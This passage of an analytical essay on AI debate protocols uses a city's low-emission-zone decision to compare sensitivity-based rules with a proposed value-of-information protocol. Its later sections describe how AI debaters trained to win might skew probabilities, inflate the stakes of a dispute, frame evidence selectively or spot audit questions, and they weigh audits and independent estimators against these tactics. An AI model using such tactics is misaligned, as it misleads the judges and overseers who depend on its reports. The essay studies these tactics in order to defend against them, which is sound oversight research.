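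This rule omits the running cost because it never affects the outcome once the other three answers are known. It was a crux earlier only because the other facts were held at their expected values.

| Alice's conclusion | Her answers | Smallest sets of answers that would flip it | Fractional block sensitivity | What Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | 100 admissions, low cost, no lost trade, no visitors | admissions | 1 | always admissions |
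| No zone | 20 admissions, high cost, lost trade, no visitors | admissions; trade and visitors together | 2 | admissions half the time, trade or visitors the other half |
| No zone | 20 admissions, low cost, no lost trade, no visitors | admissions; visitors | 2 | admissions half the time, visitors the other half |

In the first row, the zone scores 7. It would still score 1 if both the cost and trade answers were wrong, so only an error about admissions can make the conclusion false. In the second row, the zone scores −7. A large health effect would be enough to reverse the conclusion, raising the score to 1. Without that effect, the conclusion would reverse only if visitors came and the shops also kept their trade, which would give a score of 2. Bob can divide the second half of his picks between trade and visitors as he likes, because only their combined weight matters.

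The tie-breaking rule affects the second row, where the zone scores exactly 0 with visitors and a low running cost. If ties went to the zone, this pair would also flip the conclusion, and Bob would have to pick visitors for the entire second half of the time.

The fractional block sensitivity never exceeds 2 in this example, so an honest Alice is safe under any limit of 2 or more. When her conclusion is false, a single pick finds a wrong answer at least half the time. The rule never picks the running cost, and neither does the city's best plan for debating one fact at a time.

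The other two rules can easily lead to debate about a fact that doesn't matter. Suppose Alice gives the answers in the first row and is wrong only about the running cost. Under the original rule, Bob attacks her answer on the cost and wins, but the zone still scores 5. For prover-estimator debate, suppose instead that all four facts favor the zone, Alice knows this, and Bob uses the city's probabilities. His estimates are off by 0.6 for admissions, 0.5 for the running cost, 0.25 for trade and 0.9 for visitors. In the proof, an honest Alice chooses the largest error, so they debate visitors, although the zone would score 7 even without them.

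Li and colleagues' rule avoids these two mistakes, but a verdict against Alice still doesn't show that her conclusion is false. Suppose she gives the answers in the second row and is wrong only about trade. If Bob picks trade, she loses, even though the zone would score −3 and "no zone" is right. The city would be wrong to treat her loss as a reason to build.

None of the three rules uses value weights or the size of a loss. The weight of 0.1 per admission affects Bob's odds in the table only because the city's model served as the formula, and Bob learns from the formula only which option wins. A different weight can still change the result a lot. At 0.3 per admission, "no zone" is right only if the zone avoids 20 admissions, the shops lose trade and no visitors come. An error in any one of these answers would flip the conclusion, so the formula's fractional block sensitivity at those answers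 is 3. Under a limit of 2, Alice loses if she makes this claim, even if everything she says is true.

The third row of the table shows that Bob's odds don't reflect the city's expected loss from an error. If Alice is wrong about admissions, which the city estimates has a 0.4 chance, the city gives up a zone worth 7. An error about visitors has an estimated chance of 0.1 and would lose it a zone worth 4. Taking her other answers as given, the expected loss is 2.8 for admissions and 0.4 for visitors. The city therefore has seven times as much reason to check her answer on admissions, but Bob picks the two equally often because he is only trying to catch an error that would flip the conclusion.

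## A debate protocol that recurses by value of information

A literature search in December 2026 found no published debate protocol that chooses its next subclaim by value of information. The protocol below therefore combines standard decision analysis with existing debate rules, and nobody has tested it.

### The closest published work

Some AI assistants already use the selection rule to choose which questions to ask a user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe an agent that asks the question with the highest net value and acts when no question has a positive one. They tested it on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the agent kept asking about the disease for several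 rounds after a confidence-based rule would have stopped.

The agent did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty, it averaged −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, this rule cannot do worse on average than asking nothing, so the agent must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) is closer in purpose, because it is about supervising AI systems that know more than their evaluators. In its scheme, copies of a model take turns supplying information about a decision, and a person rewards each piece for how much it improved the choice. The person calculates the rewards only at the end, because otherwise a model could gain by telling only part of the truth. Suppose a true claim raises the probability of an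 event from 10% to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. A model rewarded immediately will offer the claim and leave out the context.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that if a misleading rebuttal is easy to produce but hard to answer, nobody will offer the good information under their scheme. The scheme also doesn't specify which part of an argument to examine next, which a debate protocol must do.

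### The seven steps

1. The city fixes the options and value weights before the debate. Otherwise a debater who lost on the facts could change the weights to rescue the conclusion.
2. The debaters agree on a decision model or propose rival ones. If the rival models would recommend different options, the choice between them becomes one more disputed claim.
3. Each debater gives a probability for every disputed fact, and the judge calculates values under both sets of probabilities.
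4. The judge sets aside any group of disputes that could not change the choice under either set, even if the debaters settled the whole group at once.
5. The debate recurses on the subclaim with the highest EVSI net of cost. If no single subclaim is worth a debate, the judge checks whether several debates together would be.
6. After the verdict, the judge updates the probabilities and ranks all the remaining disputes again, including any set aside earlier.
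7. The debate stops when the joint value of the remaining disputes is less than the cost of debating them.

### One run on the zone

Suppose the city and the shopkeeper are the two sides. The options are "zone" and "no zone", an avoided admission is worth 0.1, and both sides accept the formula. They disagree only about the probability of 100 avoided admissions, which the city puts at 0.4 and the shopkeeper at 0.2. Debates are 80% accurate and cost 0.05 each, and a second debate on the same fact would repeat the first one's mistakes.

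The judge can't set anything aside in step 4. Visitors alone could not change the city's choice, but the shopkeeper, who currently prefers no zone, would change sides on learning that visitors were coming.

In step 5, a debate on admissions is worth 0.76 by the city's probabilities and 0.48 by the shopkeeper's. The next most valuable debate is on lost trade by the city's probabilities (0.21) and on visitors by the shopkeeper's (0.04). Both sides should therefore want to debate admissions first. By the city's probabilities, that debate leads to one of two situations.

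| | Verdict for 100 | Verdict for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Net benefit of the zone | 3.32 | −1.36 |
| EVSI of the best single debate left | 0 | 0 |
| Joint EVSI of the three debates left | 0 | 0.08 |
| Joint EVPPI of the three facts left | 0.13 | 0.37 |

If the verdict is for 100, the shopkeeper's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives the zone a score of 1.5. If the verdict is for 20, both sides prefer no zone. The two sides disagreed before the debate but agree after either verdict.

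After a verdict for 20, the three remaining debates are together worth 0.08 to the city but would cost 0.15. A cheaper plan, which starts with visitors and continues only if the answers favor the zone, gains just 0.01 after costs. The shopkeeper would gain at most 0.02 from further debate after either verdict. A very strict judge would continue to gain $10,000 or $20,000 a year, but the inputs aren't that precise, so it seems sensible to stop.

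This one debate provides 0.76 of the 0.81 that debating all four facts would, by the city's probabilities. Krause and Guestrin found a similar result when they scheduled light sensors in a building. The lighting system did almost as well with one well-timed reading per sensor each day as with ten.

If debates are 90% accurate, the city should continue debating after a verdict for 20. The best single debate, on visitors, is worth only 0.01. But if the verdict is that visitors are coming, a debate on lost trade becomes worthwhile, and the two together are worth 0.11 for an average cost of 0.06. A judge who looked only one debate ahead would miss the value of the pair. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) addresses the same problem in choosing measurements, and proposes valuing several measurements of one item as a batch.

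### What dropping a dispute guarantees

Let R be the set of disputes still open when the debate stops. By leaving them unresolved, the city loses at most EVPPI(R) on average, calculated with its probabilities at that moment.

After a verdict for 100 admissions, this bound is 0.13. The three open facts would reverse the choice only if the running cost were high, trade fell and no visitors came. That combination has a probability of about 0.11, and the zone would then lose 1.18 on average.

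This is a bound on the expected loss, and the chance of choosing wrongly can be much larger. In the original example, learning the running cost would reverse the choice half the time but is worth only 0.15. A small bound also doesn't rule out a rare, severe loss. A dropped dispute with a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a loss of 100 adds only 0.1 to the bound, even if the city could not survive that loss.

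The bound also leaves out mistakes in the debates that took place. After an 80% accurate verdict for 100 avoided admissions, there is still a 27% chance that the zone avoids only 20. The chance that it loses money is about 25%, and the EVPI, which includes the doubt about admissions, is 0.74. A better debate on admissions could recover part of that, but little of it comes from dropping the other three disputes. Like every figure here, the bound also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate it.

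### Average case and worst case

The protocol of Li and colleagues instead guarantees that a single pass will catch a false conclusion with at least a fixed probability, no matter how Alice lies. It doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities.

Suppose Alice argues against the zone and says it avoids 20 admissions, costs 5 to run, loses the shops' trade and brings no visitors. She is right about admissions and the running cost but lying about trade and visitors. The value-based protocol picks admissions to debate, probably gets a verdict for 20 and stops without exposing the lies. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, Bob picks trade or visitors half the time and exposes a lie whenever he does.

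The city loses 2 a year if this happens. But before the debate, its own probabilities implied only a 4.5% chance that a zone avoiding 20 admissions would still be worth building. Averaged over all cases, the city loses 0.135 a year by ignoring this possibility. That loss is reasonable to accept if the probabilities are sound, but a city that distrusts them has good reason to prefer the worst-case rule.

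Lies about undebated facts also do less harm than they appear to. Alice's claim about visitors doesn't affect the value-based protocol, because the model uses a probability of 0.1 whatever she says. She benefits from lying only if she can influence that probability.

### Whether the stakes count

A guarantee about how often errors occur is enough only if no single error is very harmful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) include this condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which argues that debate training could make an AI research assistant safe to use inside a company. They limit the assistant to a setting where a few bad decisions can do little damage. They assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, because they cannot tell where the errors will occur.

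Value of information accounts for the stakes directly. The sensitivity rule doesn't, so it can have Bob check admissions and visitors equally often even though an error about admissions would cost the city more.

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes an intermediate method, which uses probabilities but ignores stakes. It tests only until every remaining possibility favors the same decision. A robot pressing a button, for instance, doesn't need to know exactly where the button is if one movement would work for all the remaining positions. When each possibility has a single best decision, the method links every two possibilities that call for different decisions and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. It then picks the test expected to remove the most weight.

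In the zone example, this rule picks admissions, then visitors, then lost trade, exactly as in the best plan with perfectly accurate debates. Unlike choosing by value one step at a time, it has a general guarantee that the expected number of tests is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of answers. For the zone that factor is about 12, which is too loose to be much use, but the method can do well in practice. Chen, Renders and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information*, used a version of it to choose which questions an automated helpline should ask about a faulty phone. The average cost was 16% lower than with common rules of thumb.

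Its weakness for a city is that it continues until the decision is certain, even if the remaining doubt concerns a few thousand dollars.

### Close calls

Suppose the city has decided to build the zone and is choosing between cameras and stickers to collect the charge. Five minor facts are in dispute, and each is equally likely to favor cameras or stickers by 0.01. The system that at least three of the facts favor is better by 0.01 to 0.05.

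In five cases out of eight, the facts split three to two, and an error about any one of the three facts in the majority would flip the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity of the true answers is 3 in those cases, so an honest Alice would lose under a limit of 2.

But choosing the wrong system would cost the city little. If it picked at random, it would be wrong half the time, yet learning all five facts would be worth only about 0.009, or $9,000 a year. Because each debate costs 0.05, the value-based protocol drops the whole dispute and lets the city choose either system.

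Rejecting a fragile argument makes more sense in training, where the goal is to avoid rewarding false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that rejecting fragile arguments makes their protocol less useful but not less safe. In the city's decision, however, rejecting every argument about the zone has the same effect as choosing "no zone".

Two options can have nearly equal expected scores without being a close call in this sense. For example, at the switchover weight of 0.0865 per admission, the expected scores are equal, and settling the number of admissions is worth more than at any other weight.

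### Combining the two rules

The two rules suit different parts of an argument. At the top, the city is choosing between options scored in dollars, so the protocol can use value of information to choose which fact to debate. Further down, the debaters are trying to establish whether a claim about that fact is true, and fractional block sensitivity can be used to choose which piece of evidence to check. A similar division has helped programs that search game trees. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports significant improvements from changing a standard search method only at the top of the tree, so that it picked the branch with the highest value of information.

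The combination also gives a bound on accuracy. Suppose Alice wants the zone, claims 100 admissions whatever the truth is, and supports the claim with published studies that have a sensitivity limit of 4. If the judge rules correctly on each study, a single pass exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4 and never defeats a true one. After n passes, a false claim survives with probability at most 0.75ⁿ, so the passes are worth at least 1.5 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) to the city. If each pass costs 0.05, the city should pay for eight, which cost 0.40 and are worth at least 1.35. A ninth would raise that minimum by less than 0.05.

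This gain shrinks quickly with depth. If each study rests on further evidence with the same limit, a pass catches a false claim with probability 1/16. Ten passes are then optimal, worth 0.71 for a cost of 0.50. With three levels, the probability falls to 1/64. The first pass is then guaranteed to add only 0.02, less than its cost of 0.05, so the guarantee alone doesn't justify even one pass.

The sensitivity rule can also take the stakes into account. In the case where the city would lose 7 from an error about admissions and 4 from an error about visitors, Bob could pick admissions with probability 7/11 and visitors with probability 4/11, instead of picking them equally often. The worst expected loss from an uncaught error would fall from 3.5 to about 2.5. This rule uses the value weights but still needs no forecast probabilities, so it may suit a city that trusts its weights more than its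 forecasts.

### Subclaims of subclaims

The number of admissions depends on other claims, which have value only if they can change the city's choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes game search in the same way, where a simulation deep in the tree normally has value only through its effect on the final move. The judge can therefore calculate the value of a deep subclaim from its effect on the city's choice. The judge first works out how each answer would change p, the probability of 100 admissions, and then puts the new p into the net benefit, 8p − 2.5.

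Suppose the city's 0.4 rests on a chain of claims, each supporting the one above it and each equally likely to be true or false. Learning that a claim in the lower three rows is true raises the probability of the claim above it from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning that it is false lowers that probability to 0.2.

| Subclaim | Probability of 100 admissions if true | If false | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zone will remove a fifth of the traffic | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
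| Drivers in similar cities gave up driving in | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| The traffic counts in those cities are accurate | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| The counting equipment worked all winter | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0 |

The last subclaim has no value of information because either answer would leave the probability above the switchover point of 0.3125. It bears on the most valuable fact in the dispute, but the debaters can ignore it unless something else moves the estimate closer to the switchover point.

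Resolving a subclaim that matters only through the claim above it can't be worth more than resolving that claim. If resolving a branch, alone or together with other disputes, isn't worth even the debate in it that takes the least effort, the judge can drop all its subclaims without examining them.

Recursion is useful when the judge is more accurate about the deeper question. If the judge is right 60% of the time about admissions but 80% of the time about traffic, a debate on admissions is worth 0.02 and a debate on traffic is worth 0.37. The city should let the debate recurse to traffic, even though certainty about traffic is worth less than certainty about admissions.

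Passing value down one level at a time can lead to a worse choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of someone choosing between rice and raw legumes, who learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Learning that boiling removes the toxins helps the person judge the warning about legumes. If they use this information only for that and then forget it, they will eat the rice, although boiled legumes would be better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose keeping everything learned at lower levels available for the final choice. They prove that, in advance, no other protocol that uses only the information the person has bought has a higher expected payoff.

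In the city's case, a finding can matter outside the branch where the debaters reached it. If a debate about admissions shows that traffic will fall by a fifth, that may also be evidence about lost trade. The judge should update every probability in the model. This is harder than updating a single branch because the facts are no longer independent.

### When options or weights are missing

The method can't calculate anything without options and weights. Dong and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of possible actions, and Buhl and colleagues excluded questions involving value judgments from their safety argument. Many public disputes lack options and weights. People arguing about whether a city's traffic policy has been a success may have no decision in mind, so there is no choice that learning a fact could improve.

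Disagreement about weights is easier to handle if people accept the options. After the debate, the judge can report the weight at which the zone breaks even. Before the debate on admissions, that weight was about $86,500 per admission avoided. A verdict for 100 lowers it to about $57,600, and a verdict for 20 raises it to about $143,000. Anyone whose weight is between those two figures should follow the verdict. The resident who values an admission at $50,000 should oppose the zone whatever the verdict on this fact.

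If there are no options to decide between, the debaters can still choose subclaims by how much the answers would change their beliefs, as Rosenberg's group did for AI risk. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares a version of its assistant that ranks questions this way with one that ranks them by their value for the task. The debaters can also use the sensitivity rule if they agree on how the subclaims combine into a conclusion.

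If someone builds a value-based debate protocol, researchers could test it on the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026). The benchmark turns each decision into an optimization problem with some facts missing, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each fact could change the best decision. Researchers could set up debates over these facts and check whether the protocol picks the ones the solver ranks highest, and whether it leads to better final choices than the older rules.

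## Whether the inputs can be trusted

To rank disputes by value of information, the judge needs probabilities, a complete list of facts and options, and a realistic estimate of how accurate each debate would be. Language models would probably supply most of these inputs. The models can make honest mistakes, and a model trained to win the debate also has an incentive to misreport these inputs.

### How good the probabilities are

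Language models now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark of real events and data series. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, a caveat the institute also gives. A comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus doesn't have this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

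A city needs a different kind of forecast, about what a policy would do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the results. Only results that became public after a model's knowledge cutoff counted. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers.

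Most of the models also estimated their uncertainty well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Vivalt suggests directing research toward questions where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy, which is close to ranking questions by EVPPI.

Nearly all of these studies were randomized experiments with detailed plans. Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast, so a dispute over a city's hospital admissions, which has no such plan, may be harder to forecast.

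Forecasts that depend on a policy being adopted may be weaker in general. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports from conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on such questions. Experts there thought models had not yet caught up with top superforecasters on these questions.

A conditional forecast can be accurate without showing what a policy would cause. If cities that create low-emission zones tend to replace their old buses at the same time, admissions will probably fall in a city that creates a zone, but the zone may not be the cause. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) says that anyone who adjusts a forecast for a new intervention has to make an assumption about how people will respond, and often leaves it unstated. For a low-emission zone, the forecaster would have to assume how many drivers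 will buy cleaner cars and how many will drive around the zone.

Researchers can rarely check a causal forecast because only one future happens. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem by using a strategy game. They copy a saved game and change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government. Then they let the game continue and score forecasts of the changed world. They describe their first tests as demonstrations, and a game is much simpler than a city.

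### Probabilities that move with the stakes

A model's probability may change when the prompt states what is at stake, even if the evidence stays the same. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this on six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. The researchers first asked only how likely the student was to drop out. In a fresh conversation they asked again, adding a penalty of 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout. A coherent model gives the same probability both times, and offers support if that probability is above 9%.

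When the models answered without working through the problem, their probabilities shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. After training on similar problems, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12.

Yamin and colleagues report that earlier evaluations found the strongest models to be fairly coherent, so the problem may be minor for good debaters. But a shift of 0.16 could take the city's probability of 100 admissions from 0.4 to 0.24, well past the switchover point of 0.3125.

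As a precaution, the city could keep the value weights sealed until everyone has submitted probabilities. This would take little extra work because the protocol already fixes the weights before the debate. Debaters may still guess the weights, but they would have to guess fairly closely to know which way to bias their probabilities.

### Models that write the decision model

In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had a language model carry out a decision analysis in four steps. The model listed the unknown factors, rated how likely each possible value was in words such as "somewhat unlikely", ranked sample outcomes against the user's goal, and chose the action with the highest expected value. A program converted the words to numbers and the rankings to scores. In choosing which crops to plant and which stocks to buy, this method was up to 40% more accurate than other ways of prompting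 the same models.

The model infers the value weights from the user's goal, but in a public dispute the city should set its own. The method also treats the factors as independent to keep the calculation simple. If shops lose trade only where traffic falls, that assumption makes lost trade falsely appear to be a crux.

A Bayesian network can represent such links as a diagram with arrows between related facts. Each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) describes using language models to fill in the tables. Its example, a health services decision with 8 variables, needs 99 numbers. Four independent facts with two answers each need only 4 probabilities, but they could need as many as 15 if any of them might depend on the others. A model can get each extra number wrong, and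 a debater can dispute it.

*Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models estimate the strength of causal effects, concludes that nobody should use their estimates in real clinical decisions yet. Vivalt's later results are more encouraging, but they concern economic experiments.

### Asking the useful question

Models seem to be worse at picking which fact to ask about than at using the facts once they have them. *From Questions to Decisions* gave four models 43 planning tasks with some facts missing. A simulated staff member knew the missing facts but answered only specific questions. For many facts that would change the best plan, the researchers added a similar fact that would not. In a task about scheduling two vans, the plan had to change because one van was due back early, but an early return for the other made no difference.

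The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. On the large tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about eleven questions per large task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Its average loss across all the tasks was 0.03 when the researchers gave it every fact at the start and 0.60 when it had to ask. A loss of 1 means the plan can't be carried out.

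A debate protocol should calculate which dispute matters, if it can, rather than rely on a model's hunch. Bayesian experimental design calculates how much the answer to each possible question is likely to reduce uncertainty. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) applied it to a version of the game Battleship. Many models asked less informative questions than the 42 human players. The Bayesian methods increased the expected information from a question by up to 0.227 bits and came within 6% of the achievable maximum.

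Measuring information in bits doesn't account for what is at stake. The same method also works with net benefit instead of bits, as long as the list includes the right facts.

### What the list leaves out

The analysis can't calculate the value of learning a fact that the model omits, however many simulations the analysts run. Suppose the zone has a 0.3 probability of pushing traffic into a neighboring district, which would lower its score by 3, and nobody mentions this. The expected loss is 0.9, so the zone's true score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the city should prefer no zone. In the corrected model, learning whether traffic will move is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, more than learning about visitors or the running cost.

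Leaving out an option distorts the estimated value of settling the disputes on the list. Say the city could build a smaller zone with half the health gain, half the running cost and no effect on shops or visitors. It would score 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, slightly less than the full zone. Including it still raises the value of settling the dispute about shops from 0.575 to 0.725, because the city could choose the smaller zone if it learned that the full zone would reduce shops' trade.

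Models can learn to notice a gap when they know which inputs a decision needs. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from some of their problems and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many minutes the support would take. Without training, the small models correctly identified what, if anything, was missing in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six were right at least 93% of the time. A policy debate is harder because nothing shows the model that an input such as diverted traffic is missing.

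The city can estimate what a search for omissions is worth. Suppose it thinks that whatever it has forgotten is equally likely to add or subtract 1. Finding out which would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, as much as settling the running cost. A forgotten effect smaller than 0.7 either way can't change the choice by itself. The size is a guess, but a record of what other cities failed to foresee would improve it.

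### Why the top dispute looks too valuable

Even if the list is complete, the estimated values will contain errors, and the top-ranked dispute's value is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose twenty disputes are each worth exactly 0.1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the twenty estimates will average about 0.19. If a debate costs 0.15, the city will hold a debate that costs more than it is worth. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 analysis of why chosen projects tend to disappoint.

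Errors in the probabilities cause a related problem: they can make the value of information too high on average, because it can't fall below zero. Learning about visitors is worth nothing when the probability of 100 admissions is 0.4. Suppose a model's estimate of that probability is equally likely to be 0.34 or 0.46. At 0.46, learning about visitors is still worth nothing. At 0.34, the zone scores −0.28 without the extra visitors, and the calculated value is 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25. The probability estimates are right on average, but the average calculated value is 0.13 instead of zero. The agent that Dong and colleagues tested may have had a similar problem when it asked questions that weren't worth asking.

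A second, independent set of estimates would solve the first problem. The judge could use one set to pick the dispute and the other to decide whether it is worth debating, since the selection wouldn't bias the second set upward for that dispute. But asking the same model again doesn't produce independent estimates. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 standard deviations on average, while its average error was 0.098, so the second run repeats most of the error in the first.

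A model from a different developer is a better source, but adding more models doesn't always help. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best scored 0.26 below.

### A reason to misreport

The city currently favors building the zone, so a debater who supports it gains if nobody examines lost trade. Debating that dispute is worth 0.575 when the probability of a loss is 0.25. If the supporter persuades the judge that the probability is 0.02, the value falls to 0.02 × 2.3 = 0.046, and the judge drops the dispute if a debate costs 0.1. The lower probability also raises the zone's score from 0.7 to 1.62, though the supporter hasn't had to win any argument about trade.

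A much smaller lie is enough when the debates are imperfect. With 80% accuracy, a debate on lost trade is worth 0.205 if the probability is 0.25 but only 0.096 if it is 0.20. So the supporter needs to lower the estimate by only five points, which would be hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion.

Exaggerating the stakes of a dispute can also distort the choice of debates. Suppose the judge has time for two debates, and the supporter claims that the zone is equally likely to raise or lower the city's property tax revenue by 3. The claim looks impartial because it leaves the zone's expected score at 0.7. But the calculated value of settling the revenue question is 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15, which ranks it second, after admissions, and leaves no time to debate lost trade. If nobody can know the answer for another ten years, the judge uses one of the two debates and learns nothing from it.

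The trick is risky for the supporter, because a judge who guesses might rule that revenue will fall, and the city would then drop the zone. An opponent has less to lose, since the city was going to build the zone anyway.

Using a general accuracy figure of 80% for all debates invites this kind of abuse, so each debate's accuracy should be estimated separately. The tax dispute would need an accuracy of 65% to be worth its cost of 0.1, so before scheduling a debate, the judge should ask which existing evidence could settle it.

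Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found similar incentives to confuse the judge or stall in a simplified mathematical model of debate. Their debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who will hear only a limited number. The truth is guaranteed to come out if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on. With fewer turns it may not, and a city with four disputes and time for two debates is in that position.

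### Choosing what the judge sees

Someone can gain by choosing which evidence to produce, even without lying about it. In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict at 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, and the judge knows the design and sees the result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, correctly reasoning that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty.

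An opponent of the zone could do the same with admissions. Suppose the opponent commissions a study that always reports 20 admissions when the true number is 20, but also reports 20 in 68% of cases when the true number is 100. After a report of 20, the probability of 100 admissions is 0.3125, which is the switchover point, so the city may as well drop the zone. If it does, it will drop the zone 87% of the time, although a fully informed city would drop it only 60% of the time. The study is worth nothing to the city, which would score 0.7 without it and 0.13 × 5.5 = 0.7 with it.

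The supporter does best with no investigation, because the city already favors the zone. So a debater might try to get a dispute dropped even when lying about the evidence is impossible.

Real debaters can also choose their words. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to framing, which they model as wording that shifts the receiver's belief before any evidence arrives. They used language models to search for the most effective wording. A supporter who calls lost trade "a short adjustment period" might lower the judge's estimate by the five points needed without stating a false number that anyone could catch.

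### Accepting either side's probabilities

The protocol drops a dispute only if its value is low under both sides' probabilities. The supporter's lie about trade therefore doesn't prevent that debate, because the shopkeeper's side still gives a probability of 0.25, under which the dispute's value is 0.575.

The drawback is that either side alone can now keep any dispute in the debate. An opponent could add ten claims like the one about tax revenue, and debating them all would cost 1.0, more than the zone's whole expected benefit. A cap on the number of disputes each side can protect would limit the waste. Honest debaters would also have to choose which disputes to protect, but they can do that with the same value calculations.

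The rule doesn't help when both sides are wrong in the same direction. The shopkeeper and the zone's supporters may both be indifferent to the neighboring district, so neither would have a reason to give diverted traffic a high probability. Two debaters that are copies of one model may also make the same honest mistake. The city could let a third party, such as the neighboring district's council, submit its own probabilities, though this would make the list longer.

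### Scoring audited claims

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probability. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 0.25 expects a penalty of 0.1875 for reporting 0.25 and 0.2404 for reporting 0.02. The difference is the square of the gap between the two reports, 0.23² or about 0.053.

The judge can't check every claim, but could audit a random one in ten and fine the debaters based on their scores, though the fines would have to be large. An honest report of 0.25 leads to an 80% accurate debate, which would stop the zone 35% of the time. To deter a report of 0.02, the maximum fine would have to be about 66 times what the zone is worth to the supporter. A report of 0.20 would raise the expected fine in an audit by only 0.05² = 0.0025 of the maximum, so the maximum would have to be 1,400 times what the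 zone is worth.

Nobody could impose such a large penalty on a shopkeeper, but developers can make the penalties for AI debaters as large as they like. However, a huge penalty that arrives at random makes training noisy. Developers would also need many audits to identify a liar from the scores. It would take about 57 audited claims for the loss in score from reporting 0.02 instead of an honest 0.25 to stand out from chance by two standard errors, and about 1,200 for the loss from reporting 0.20.

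Audits are also expensive. If a thorough study costs ten times as much as a debate, auditing one in ten dropped disputes costs as much on average as debating all of them.

Some claims can never be audited directly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a forecast that influences what people do also affects which of its predictions can be checked. If the city builds the zone, the shops' accounts will show whether the supporter was right about trade, but if the opponent's exaggeration stops the zone, there will be no accounts to check it against. Penalties that depend on the outcome therefore fall only on debaters who argue for action.

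A fairer audit would use questions that already have answers. Developers could mix in disputes about cities that built zones years ago, withhold the results, and score the debaters on those disputes. This works only if the debaters can't tell which disputes are tests.

The audit should cover the whole range a debater gives, because yes-or-no questions can miss serious errors. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave better yes-or-no forecasts in a simulated world but worse ranges at the longest horizon. The errors were in the upper end of the range, because the models extended fast growth too far when it was about to collapse, as in epidemics and housing bubbles. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform could end it but still followed the trend to a median forecast about seven million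 times too high. More capable models did better when growth was linear. These errors therefore matter more for a debate about closing schools in an epidemic than for one about a low-emission zone, where nearby trade is unlikely to grow exponentially.

### An estimator with no side

A third model with no stake in the verdict could supply the probabilities. The estimator in prover-estimator debate doesn't qualify, because its score is the negative of the prover's. An independent estimator would be scored only by audits. The city would ask it about each fact without showing it the value weights, which would avoid the shift that Yamin and colleagues measured.

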